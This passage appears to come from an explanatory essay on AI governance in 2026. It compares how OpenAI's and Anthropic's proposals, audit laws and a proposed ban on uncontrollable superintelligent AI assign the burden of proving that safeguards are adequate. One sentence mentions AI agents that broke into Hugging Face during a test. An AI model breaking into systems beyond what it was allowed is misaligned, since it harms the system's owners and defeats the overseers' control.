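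Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed within hours that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit. This puts the burden of proof on the developer more plainly than either of Anthropic's versions. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores. If only the company can tell whether it has reached a limit, it also decides when it has to show that its safeguards are adequate.

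Altman and Brockman have a good argument for applying the same standards to all companies. OpenAI says it paused training despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. If only careful companies accept the burden of proof, the others gain an advantage.

Under an audit law, such as the one in Illinois, an auditor checks the developer's evidence. The value of that check depends on what the auditor has to confirm and what the law covers. Confirming that a company followed its own safety plan doesn't show that the plan was any good. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California's frontier AI act and the European Union's AI Act in mind, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, so rules with that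 scope might not cover them.

| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | What happens if nobody can show it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August 2026 | OpenAI must rule out Critical capability or apply stricter controls | The stricter controls apply |
| OpenAI's staged reviews, November 2026 | The developer must satisfy its own safety review | The model stays at its present stage |
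| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic assesses its own models and safeguards | Development may continue if it has no significant lead |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The government must find an imminent risk of mass harm | The company may release the model |
| Amodei's fifth principle, November 2026 | The government must find that abilities have outgrown safeguards | The proposal doesn't settle it |
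| Altman and Brockman's proposal | The developer must show adequate safeguards at each limit | The developer shouldn't pass the limit, but nobody has said who would stop it |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control. The ban would not depend on evidence about safeguards, but officials would still have to decide which systems are too powerful to control. A developer will say that its new model isn't one of them, which is a claim about everything the model could do.
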